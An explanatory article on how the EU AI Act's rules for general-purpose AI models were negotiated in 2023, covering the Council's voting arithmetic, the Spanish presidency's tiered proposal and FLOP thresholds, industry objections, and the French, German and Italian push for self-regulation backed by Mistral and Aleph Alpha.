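# Open-source exemptions and the systemic-risk tier in the EU AI Act

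## How the EU makes a law, and what a general-purpose AI model is

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others, such as software that ranks job applicants. It also has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models that products like ChatGPT are built on. The 2021 proposal had no such chapter, and in late 2023 a dispute over whether to add one nearly caused the whole law to fail.

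One side wanted duties on the companies that build powerful models, however customers use them, while the other wanted duties only for particular applications, such as a hiring tool or a medical assistant.

France, Germany and Italy led the resistance to rules on models. The way the EU legislates allowed these three governments, out of 27, to hold up the law.

### Commission, Parliament and Council

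The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission is the EU's executive, and with few exceptions it alone may propose a law. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit. Both examine the proposal and may amend it. Each government sends the minister responsible for the subject to the Council, so energy ministers meet on energy, as the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU explains. A proposal becomes law only if Parliament and the Council approve an identical text, according to the European Parliament.

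Officials do much of the Council's work before ministers meet. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts handles the technical points, and Coreper, a committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, handles the politically sensitive ones. The Council can also adopt a "general approach", which gives Parliament an early idea of its position. It adopted its general approach on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

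Under the rotating presidency, one member state chairs nearly all of these meetings for six months and then hands over to the next. The state in the chair sets the agenda, suggests compromises among the governments and negotiates with Parliament on their behalf. The Council of the EU describes it as an honest broker that may not favour its own preferences. Spain held the presidency from July to December 2023 and Belgium from January to June 2024, so Spain had to finish negotiating the AI Act by the end of December or leave it to Belgium.

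### What happens in a trilogue

Parliament and the Council mostly settle the text of a law in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission, though they could instead send drafts back and forth in formal readings. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, traces the practice to the early 1990s and counts 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024. Of the 415 legislative proposals in that period, 118 went through without a trilogue.

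The rapporteur, the member of Parliament in charge of the file, leads Parliament's team, which also includes "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The presidency speaks for the Council. The negotiators work from a four-column document. Three columns hold the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and the fourth holds the compromise wording they have provisionally agreed so far.

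Much of the work on that fourth column happens in technical meetings, where staff of the three institutions go through the articles to prepare for the politicians' negotiations. Del Monte notes that the line between technical and political questions is not always clear, and that staff and politicians hold bilateral meetings alongside the official ones. Parliament's rules require its negotiators to report to their committee after each trilogue, but do not provide for publishing what happened in the meeting. Outsiders usually learn about the state of a negotiation from leaks.

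A trilogue deal is provisional. Parliament's committee and then its full assembly must approve it, and so must the Council. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments at that point, but any amendment that passes reopens the text with the Council. The Council presidency must likewise negotiate a deal that enough governments will vote for, or it will fail.

### How a few large states can block a text

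The Council adopts most laws by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page, this requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

States with more than 35% of the population can therefore stop a law, provided at least four states oppose it. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), also writing for Parliament's research service, explain the four-state minimum as a way to keep the larger states from joining together to stop proposals.

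For votes in 2023, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) put Germany at 18.59% of the population, France at 15.16% and Italy at 13.32%. Adding up the shares for a few possible coalitions gives:

| States not voting in favour | Share of EU population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.07% | No, only three states |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.19% | Yes |
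| Germany, France, Ireland, Croatia | 35.74% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Malta, Luxembourg | 34.01% | No, too few people |

The three governments therefore needed only one more state to form a blocking minority, and even Malta, with 0.12% of the population, would have been enough. If one of the three had dropped out, the other two would have needed two more states. Germany and France would have needed two with a little over 1.25% of the population between them. France and Italy would have needed two with more than 6.5%, such as Spain or Poland plus any other state. These numbers matter even without a vote, because a presidency can work out whether a proposal would be blocked before it offers Parliament anything.

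### The 2021 proposal and its trouble with GPT-4

The European Commission based its proposal on how AI is used. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* accompanying the draft, the Commission promised to impose regulatory burdens only where an AI system was likely to pose high risks to fundamental rights and safety. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) described four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The draft banned practices that posed an unacceptable risk. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mostly had to disclose that they were AI.

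Most of the law's requirements applied to high-risk systems. Their makers had to meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and pass a conformity assessment before selling them. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

Whether a system was high-risk depended mostly on its "intended purpose", the use its maker specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to Maastricht University's *AI-assisted consumer* (2023), a system was high-risk if its intended purpose appeared in a list annexed to the law, which covered areas such as education, immigration, critical infrastructure and hiring. A company that sold software for sorting job applications could find its product on the list and know what it had to do.

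The method came from EU product-safety law. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the Parliament, wrote in *A law for foundation models* (2023) that it had worked well for years on stable products with narrow purposes, such as toasters and toys. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can write poems, summarise contracts, produce computer code and rank job applicants. It has either no intended purpose or thousands, and the annexed list has no entry for a model that can be used for almost anything.

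The gap was foreseeable. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that also had no intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. They attribute the gap to path dependence, since the Commission had chosen the use-based approach in a February 2020 white paper and kept to it.

The 2021 draft would still have applied to some uses of GPT-4. If a European firm built a recruitment tool on the model, it would be giving the model a purpose on the high-risk list, and would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. Zenner objects that the firm would be responsible for training data and design choices that it never made and cannot inspect, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, while OpenAI would have no comparable obligations. The draft expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate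 with their customers, but went no further.

Both camps could use these facts. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that each use of a foundation model has its own risks. A defender of the 2021 design can agree and conclude that the law should look at each use. The other camp can reply that some faults enter earlier, and only the model's builder can find or fix them. Zenner's example is language bias. OpenAI knew that GPT-4's training data leaned towards English, because over 60% of all websites are in English, and every product built on the model inherits that bias. Most of the later argument depended on the factual question of how much of the danger enters at this stage and how much only when somebody puts the model to use.

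*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the website ai-regulation.com, describes how the governments tried to amend the draft before 2023. Slovenia's presidency in 2021 expressly excluded general-purpose AI. France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. The Council's general approach of December 2022 kept that idea but left the details to later implementing rules, and a company could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, put duties on the models themselves.

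### The terms

The 2023 drafts used the term "foundation models". Parliament's definition, taken from Stanford University, was a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Zenner reports that AI researchers criticised this as too inclusive because it covered small developers as well as large ones.

The enacted law uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Article 3 sets no numerical threshold for these criteria. The definition applies however the company brings the model to market, so it covers freely downloadable models as well as those offered through a paid service. It excludes models used only for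 research, development or prototyping before release.

An AI model is one part of an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model such as GPT-4 with a chat window and other software. The European Commission treats the interface as a component of the system, so it considers an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) to normally be a system that contains a general-purpose model. The distinction determines which chapter of the law applies, because the high-risk rules cover systems and the chapter that governments fought over in 2023 covers models.

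The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that gives a model away for free in the course of its business is also a provider. A firm that builds a model into its own system, like the recruitment firm above, is a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or somebody else's.

People often confuse open-weight models with open-source ones. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone who has those numbers and enough hardware can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model must also have a licence that lets people use, study, change and share it freely. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, met only the first definition. Anyone could download the weights, but the licence barred using the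 model's output to improve rival models, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Mistral, the French start-up that lobbied hardest against rules on models, released its first model that September under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Multiplying the combined speed of the chips by the time they ran gives an estimate of the FLOP used in a training run. A thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is slightly below the 10^25 threshold in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, above which the law presumes that a model belongs to its stricter class.

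That class is for models with "systemic risk". By mid-2023, Bruegel and Zenner had both proposed a special class, modelled on the EU's rules for very large online platforms. Bruegel's reasons were largely about size, since big developers can afford compliance and a small firm with few customers does less damage when something goes wrong. The enacted definition, Article 3(65), starts from what the model can do. A systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's builder through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products.

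"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. The requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to these capabilities causes more difficulty. Small models also produce biased or invented answers, so a strict reader could conclude that such faults are never systemic risks, however many people they reach. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raised this problem soon after the December deal, but the wording still became law.

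## The tiered proposal of autumn 2023 and its collapse on 10 November

Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page. It went into the trilogues asking for duties on every company that built a foundation model, regardless of what its customers did with the model. Neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed such duties.

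### Article 28b

Parliament put these duties in a new Article 28b, which Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces in full. Before releasing a foundation model, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any remaining risks. It would have had to check its training data for bias and test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, for instance with the help of independent experts. The provider would also have had to limit energy use, run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database, write documentation for firms building on the model, and keep that documentation for ten years.

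Providers of models for generating text, images, audio or video also had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Article 28b had no size threshold, so a ten-person start-up with a small foundation model had the same duties as OpenAI. It also expressly covered models "provided under free and open source licences". Elsewhere, Parliament's text included an open-source exemption, which did not cover foundation models. Open Future, a think tank that works on digital openness, doubted in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) that the exemption covered much beyond components that do nothing on their own.

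Open Future also found a contradiction between Article 28b and Recital 12b, which was in the preamble to Parliament's text. Under the recital, publishing open-source components in an open repository should not count as placing them on the market. The article's duties depended on placing a model on the market or putting it into service, so it was unclear whether they applied to a developer who uploaded a model for anyone to download. An EU court would use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital cannot override a clear one, so the cautious reading was that the duties applied. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, made the same complaint in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* and asked for changes to the binding text.

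Open Future also argued that only the largest companies could afford to comply with duties so broad and vague, noting that the article used the word "appropriate" six times. It proposed basic duties for all foundation models, including open ones, and further duties for models that companies deployed at scale or sold. Open Future published this in May 2023, five months before the Spanish presidency offered Parliament something similar.

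### The Spanish tiers

On 17 October the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), ahead of the negotiation with Parliament on 24 October. The news outlet Euractiv saw the note and described it as a series of possible compromises, including one on foundation models. A group of European companies summarised the part on foundation models in a statement discussed below, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023).

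Under the Spanish plan, providers of all foundation models would have transparency duties. They would document the model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks, and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff try to make the model misbehave. "Very capable" foundation models, which the presidency wanted to define by the computation (FLOP) used in training, would also undergo red-teaming by vetted outside testers. A separate tier covered general-purpose AI systems "at scale", meaning products with more than a certain number of registered business users or consumers, regardless of how capable the underlying model was.

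The presidency had not settled the FLOP threshold. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26 during the trilogues. A thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would reach 10^21 in about 17 minutes and 10^26 in a little over three years. The lowest threshold would have put start-ups and university laboratories in the "very capable" tier, while the highest would probably have excluded every model then on the market.

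Parliament gave up a good deal by accepting tiers. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe this as abandoning the plan to regulate every foundation model. The table compares Article 28b with their summary of the draft that the presidency wrote after the October trilogue.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency's draft, November 2023 |
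|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All foundation models | All foundation models |
| Copyright | Generative models: a public summary of copyrighted training data | All foundation models: proof of compliance with copyright law |
| Registration in the EU database | All foundation models | Only the most powerful |
| Risk assessment | All foundation models | Only the most powerful |
| Outside scrutiny | All foundation models, for instance through independent experts | Only the most powerful, through audits |

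Most developers would have been left with only paperwork. In return, Parliament would have had binding rules on the models that worried it most. The Council would also have conceded something, because Article 4b of its own text had no separate rules for the models underneath general-purpose systems, as the Council later described the difference.

The 24 October trilogue ended with the two sides close to agreement on tiers. They had not decided how to recognise a model in the strictest tier, now called "high-impact", according to Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023). They left that question to staff and scheduled the next trilogue for 6 December.

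### What the companies objected to

In its October 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google called FLOP, user numbers and the quantity of training data unsuitable for determining risk. It asked negotiators to drop the "at scale" tier.

Google argued against the FLOP threshold by comparing two hypothetical models trained with the same amount of computation. One developer checks its data for bias and tests its model continually for safety, and the other does neither, so the models pose very different risks. This is true, but it would only count against the Spanish proposal if the threshold were meant to measure risk. The presidency wanted the threshold to identify the models that outsiders should examine, and the examination would then show which developers had been careful.

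Google also argued that better methods keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given level of performance. It conceded that larger models are more capable if architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, but said these change all the time in practice. Its examples are weaker than the general point. It cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models that perform surprisingly well, but they are small in parameter count. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more FLOP than a larger one trained on little. Its other example, LoRA, is a way of adapting an already trained model with little computation. Still, the objection means that any fixed threshold will need revision, a problem that became more serious after the law passed.

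User numbers are a worse criterion. Google pointed out that a tool with few users can do great harm if they are decision-makers in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivial tasks. A provider also learns its user numbers only after release, and it is unclear how to count users of a model that other companies have built into hundreds of products. Google admitted that known harms become more probable as use spreads, which is the reason for having an "at scale" tier, since a biased answer does more damage when ten million people receive it. But Google was right that this tier overlapped confusingly with the others. The enacted law has no separate tier for popular products, although the number of business users can still help to put a model in the systemic-risk tier.

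Google claimed in the same passage that risk comes from harmful capabilities, not from scale of use alone. That is a good argument against a tier for popular products and for a tier for very capable models.

As an alternative, Google proposed performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. Such tests measure how a model performs rather than the FLOP and data used to build it. But regulators had no agreed tests for foundation models. Google called the field of benchmarks and evaluations very nascent and wanted voluntary codes to work out the details, so in the short term its proposal would have left the law without a binding way to decide which models needed scrutiny. A test result also depends on the safety features in place on the day. Google acknowledged in its paper that some ways of releasing a model let others remove its safety filters, which is a particular problem for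 open-weight models.

Google also opposed mandatory external red-teaming. It argued that there were too few qualified testers, that the industry had no settled standards for the work, and that a tester might see the secrets of several competitors. It proposed instead that companies disclose their red-teaming methods but keep the results private. A shortage of testers was plausible in 2023, but under Google's proposal regulators would not learn from the disclosures whether a model had failed its tests.

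The European AI Forum, which describes itself as the voice of Europe's AI companies, published a statement on the day of the trilogue with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, Lengoo and Nyonic. The Forum accepted tiers in principle but objected to defining them by FLOP, arguing that FLOP had no correlation with capability beyond the fact that a model might be "large". This went further than Google, which accepted that the two are correlated, other things being equal. The Forum also took FLOPS to mean operations per second and associated them mainly with ordinary processors (CPUs), whereas the threshold counts the total operations in a training run, most of which developers run on graphics processors (GPUs).

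It also objected on more practical grounds that a fixed number would need constant updating and be easy to evade, and that the presidency had not explained how a company should carry out the basic duties or protect its trade secrets while doing so. These were fair points about a plan that was still only a few paragraphs of a negotiating note.

The Forum proposed dividing models by openness. Every provider would document its model and do internal red-teaming. A provider that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. All other providers would have to undergo regular external red-teaming before release and audits afterwards, and share information with the firms that built on their models.

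This plan would have been strict on closed models, even small ones. For open models, it relied on publication instead of supervision. Publication helps outsiders find faults, and the Forum was right that secrecy makes risks hard to evaluate. But publication cannot undo a dangerous capability once the weights are on thousands of computers, and the most powerful open model in the world would have had no outside test before release. The Spanish presidency, by contrast, had proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source models, as Mangin reported for the news service Agence Europe in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Parliament's exemption already left out foundation models, so open-source developers could expect little from either side of the negotiations that autumn.

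Google and the Forum also argued that tiers abandoned the Act's risk-based approach, which looks at what a system is for. Google preferred the Council's text because it regulated uses. Microsoft (2023) also appealed to the risk-based approach, but argued in its recommendations for the trilogue that the Council's text deviated from it, because it could impose high-risk requirements on many low-risk systems. Microsoft welcomed Parliament's more targeted rules for foundation models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, in its assessment of the December deal, offers a reasonable answer to the charge against tiers. Some risks of highly capable models are not confined to any one application, so a risk-based law has to deal with them somewhere, and a new category for them extends the approach without abandoning it. The strength of this answer depends on the evidence that such risks exist.

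The tiers also had supporters outside Parliament. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* presents a letter in which researchers and civil society groups argued that the G7's code of conduct, the British and American safety institutes and the White House's executive order were all non-regulatory, and that only Europe was in a position to enforce rules on foundation models.

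### From 5 to 10 November

The presidency presented its draft on Sunday 5 November, according to Kohn and van Neerven, and Euractiv revealed it on Tuesday 7 November. Under the draft, all providers of foundation models would have to document their models' capabilities and limits and show that they respected copyright law. Providers of "high-impact" models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Providers that licensed a general-purpose system to a customer for a high-risk use would have to give that customer the information needed to comply.

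That Tuesday, the presidency also proposed how to enforce these duties. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that only the Commission would have investigated providers, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and that it could have demanded access to a model. For high-impact models, it would have had to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. National authorities would have enforced the rest of the Act, so the plan would have moved power over the largest AI companies from the member states to the Commission.

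The draft left open which models were high-impact. On Wednesday 8 November the offices of Parliament's two rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, sent the other negotiating members their answer. They proposed four criteria, which DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) lists:

- the size of the training data sample
- the number of the model's parameters
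- the computing resources
- the model's results on performance benchmarks

IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* describes these as containing firm thresholds, though neither account gives the figures. The Commission would have decided how to measure models against them and adjusted the thresholds as technology changed. The first three criteria measure what goes into a model and the last measures what comes out, so the rapporteurs had adopted Google's preferred test while keeping two of the measures Google had called unsuitable. The parameter count was the weakest of the four criteria, and LLaMA and Mistral 7B were good counterexamples to it.

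The two sides also disagreed about who should set the criteria. In the presidency's draft, the Commission would have set them in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Kohn and van Neerven report that Parliament wanted them in the Act itself because it considered the choice too important to hand over. Parliament cannot amend the Commission's secondary legislation. Under the presidency's draft, MEPs would have voted for strict duties without knowing which companies had to meet them, and the companies could have spent another 18 months lobbying over the criteria.

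This disagreement became irrelevant on Thursday 9 November, when several governments, most prominently France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. Kohn and van Neerven call this a sudden U-turn and attribute it to pressure from national AI companies, in particular Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which feared falling further behind their American and Chinese competitors. According to Mangin, the governments' own reason was that the law should address the risks of AI systems and not regulate the models.

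The companies' fear is hard to understand, because the strict tier would mainly have affected non-European companies. The most likely explanation is that nobody knew where the threshold would be. The possible values spanned a factor of 100,000, so a European start-up could hardly rely on being too small for the tier, and it presumably hoped to grow. Even so, the governments went further than Aleph Alpha had in public. Sixteen days earlier, the company had signed a statement that accepted tiers and asked for external testing and audits of closed models.

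DLA Piper dates the breakdown to Friday 10 November, when negotiators from Parliament and the Council met to continue work on the text. The larger member states now wanted to withdraw the tiered approach, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven, who report the early ending, place it at the Council working party on 9 November. Parliament has no seat there, so these were almost certainly two meetings.

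The presidency could not simply carry on with its draft. France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law, and Mangin's report suggests they were not alone in their opposition. Parliament had already given up its rules for all foundation models in exchange for strict rules on a few, and the three governments now proposed to remove those too.

The short time left made the dispute harder to resolve. Staff were due to meet again on 14 November and several more times before the trilogue on 6 December, and the Spanish presidency would end on 31 December. Spain went back to the governments that had raised the issue to look for terms they could accept.

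## The French, German and Italian paper and Mistral's case against regulating models

Eight days after the talks broke down, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Reuters saw a copy and reported on 18 November 2023 that the three governments had agreed on how the EU should regulate AI. The document is a "non-paper", the Brussels name for an informal text that governments circulate to promote a position without formally committing to it.

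### What the three governments proposed

The governments welcomed the Commission's 2021 proposal and the Spanish presidency's search for a compromise. They wanted rules that would let European companies emerge as global competitors. Their main principle was that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. This wording accurately described the Commission's draft, but Parliament had voted in June to regulate the models as well.

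The governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, which they distinguished from the models inside them. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law could then apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4.

For foundation models, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow the G7's Hiroshima process principles and Article 69 of the draft Act, which only encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes. The "un-tested" objection applied to some of the Spanish plan, since outside audits of foundation models were new. It was weaker against documentation, which many developers already published, and mandatory self-regulation of foundation models was also untested.

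The mandatory part was the model card, a document that developers would have to make available for each foundation model, with the information needed to understand how it works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments' examples were the number of parameters, the intended use and potential limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security. The list did not include training data or copyright, although Parliament and the Spanish presidency had both wanted rules on copyright. Meyer notes that the creative industries supported regulating models largely because they wanted to know where the training data came from.

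The governments suggested that an "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish any suspected violation. Publication might itself have penalised developers, because a start-up could lose customers over a suspicion that later proved wrong. The governments did not explain whether the body could demand access to a model, as the Commission could have done under the Spanish plan.

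There would be no sanctions at first. Before that could change:

1. An observation period would have to pass. The governments did not propose a length.
2. Developers would have to breach the transparency requirements of the codes repeatedly.
3. Somebody would have to notice and report the breaches, and the developers would have to leave them uncorrected.
4. Officials would have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of possible remedies.

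Even then, the governments wrote only that a sanction system "could" follow, and creating one would presumably have required a new law. The trigger also covered only transparency, so a developer whose model had failed its security tests would have complied by reporting the failure accurately on the model card.

The governments rejected tiers in a single sentence without giving a reason. They did not mention open-source models, although Mistral had released its first model under an open-source licence two months earlier. Under their proposal, a developer who gave a foundation model away would have had to provide a model card like any other developer.

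In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. His claim that there would be no external check went too far, since the governance body could have checked the model cards. But the governments had no good answer to his question, because for an unknown number of years a developer that ignored the code would have faced only bad publicity.

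Parliament reacted angrily, with one member calling the proposal "a declaration of war", according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Axel Voss, a German member involved in the negotiations, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which were exactly what Parliament was asking for, as Meyer reported. Voss had a point about the basic duties, since both sides wanted developers to document their models. They disagreed about whether this should be enforceable and whether the most powerful models needed outside testers.

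### Mistral's argument

Arthur Mensch founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix in April 2023. He later told a French parliamentary inquiry that their time at large American companies had convinced them that an oligopoly was forming (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). They gave models away for anyone to modify and run, which he described as a way to displace established companies.

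Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that in October 2023 Mensch described Mistral's models as middleware, "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write ordinary software or malware. He thought that the developers who build applications should be responsible for making them safe, not the start-ups that build the models.

Mensch gave a fuller version of this argument on 16 November, two days before the news of the joint paper, in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He called a foundation model the engine behind some applications and argued that nobody can regulate "an engine devoid of usage". He compared foundation models to the C programming language, which can be used to write malware. Governments ban the malware and strengthen networks against it, he argued, but they do not regulate C. He wrote that foundation models offer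 "a higher level of abstraction" than C, but that nothing in their behaviour justified a different kind of law.

The comparison with C works for many uses. It would be absurd to hold the designers of C responsible for every program written in it, and a model builder cannot foresee everything its customers will do. But someone writing malware in C has to know how to write malware, and a language model can supply some of that knowledge, so its "higher level of abstraction" is a reason to treat it differently. A model also has a provider who chose its training data and can test it before release.

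The claim that nothing in models' behaviour justified new rules was empirical, because it depended on what the models could do. It was more plausible for Mistral's first small model than for the largest models of 2023, and it could not settle how the law should treat later models.

Mistral denied that it wanted to block the law. Mensch's argument is consistent with that denial, because he accepted rules on uses of AI, which made up most of the Act. But governments that took up his argument in November 2023 put the whole Act at risk.

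### Cédric O and Aleph Alpha

Mistral's lobbyist, Cédric O, advised the French president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and was secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty".

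Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that O had argued the opposite in 2022, when he said as secretary of state that Europe needed more regulation, even if its framework then differed from the American one. The group also reports that the French ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies, but does not claim that the authority found him in breach. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued with O on X, saying that former officeholders should stay out of politics connected to their old portfolio.

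The group's best evidence of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, another French start-up. Polu attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. He wrote afterwards that, for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha had similar access. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole cabinet at a government retreat in August. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models.

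German digital minister Volker Wissing used almost the same words after the three governments reached their agreement. He told Reuters that Germany had to regulate applications and not the technology "if we want to play in the top AI league ...". Euronews' *EU AI Act* carried the interview.

Andrulis had presented a more detailed case to the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2023. In his written statement (*Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*), he asked how a small company was supposed to meet Article 28b, Parliament's draft rules for foundation models. He argued that identifying risks to health, the environment, democracy and the rule of law would require expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection and safety, which a small company would have to hire or buy at an unpredictable cost. He was not surprised that rich non-European companies were calling for strong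 regulation, since they had armies of lawyers.

Andrulis also wanted AI providers to be transparent about their methods, so that companies using generative AI in high-risk areas could meet their own responsibilities. This supports placing at least some duties on model builders. In October, his company signed the statement that accepted tiers in principle.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". This is plausible but hard to prove from meetings and similar wording. The Commission's 2021 draft already followed the principle, so the governments did not need to learn it from a start-up. The companies more likely made them care about it enough to stop the talks. Larger companies, including Apple, Ericsson, Google and SAP, also backed the joint paper in a letter, according to GZERO Media.

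### Does the risk lie in the use?

A model's wrong answer can hurt someone when a hospital uses it for diagnosis, but not when a novelist uses it to invent names. The hospital also knows its patients, staff and procedures, which the model's builder does not. This is the best reason to regulate how models are used, and everyone in the dispute agreed that the law should do so.

But a fault in the model, like the language bias in Zenner's example, affects both of them. Bareis thought the joint paper would shift compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies that adapt their models. Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* similarly argues that the rules would mainly affect everyday uses and smaller businesses while a handful of large developers regulated themselves.

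Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, put this in economic terms in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Law and economics usually assigns a duty to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker argued that the duty should fall on the model's builder, because correcting an error once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand applications.

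The argument holds for faults that the builder can find before release, such as a language bias or a security hole, but not when a hospital uses a chatbot for a task the chatbot does badly. It therefore supports some duties at both levels. The three governments partly agreed, since they wanted each developer to publish model cards to inform the companies that build on models. But they gave those companies no way to insist on getting that information. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) pointed out that model providers often have more bargaining power than application developers in contract negotiations.

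Not all small companies sided with Mistral. Stanford CRFM reports that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. This makes sense, because far more small European firms were going to use these models than build them.

Mensch's approach works least well for models that anyone can download. A regulator can check a company that sells a hiring tool, but a criminal running a model on a private computer will not register as a user or follow instructions. Mensch would ban the harmful act and strengthen defences, which is also how the law deals with malware. Hacker replies that people who download a model can remove its safety features, sometimes without meaning to, so regulation has to cover the release of powerful models too.

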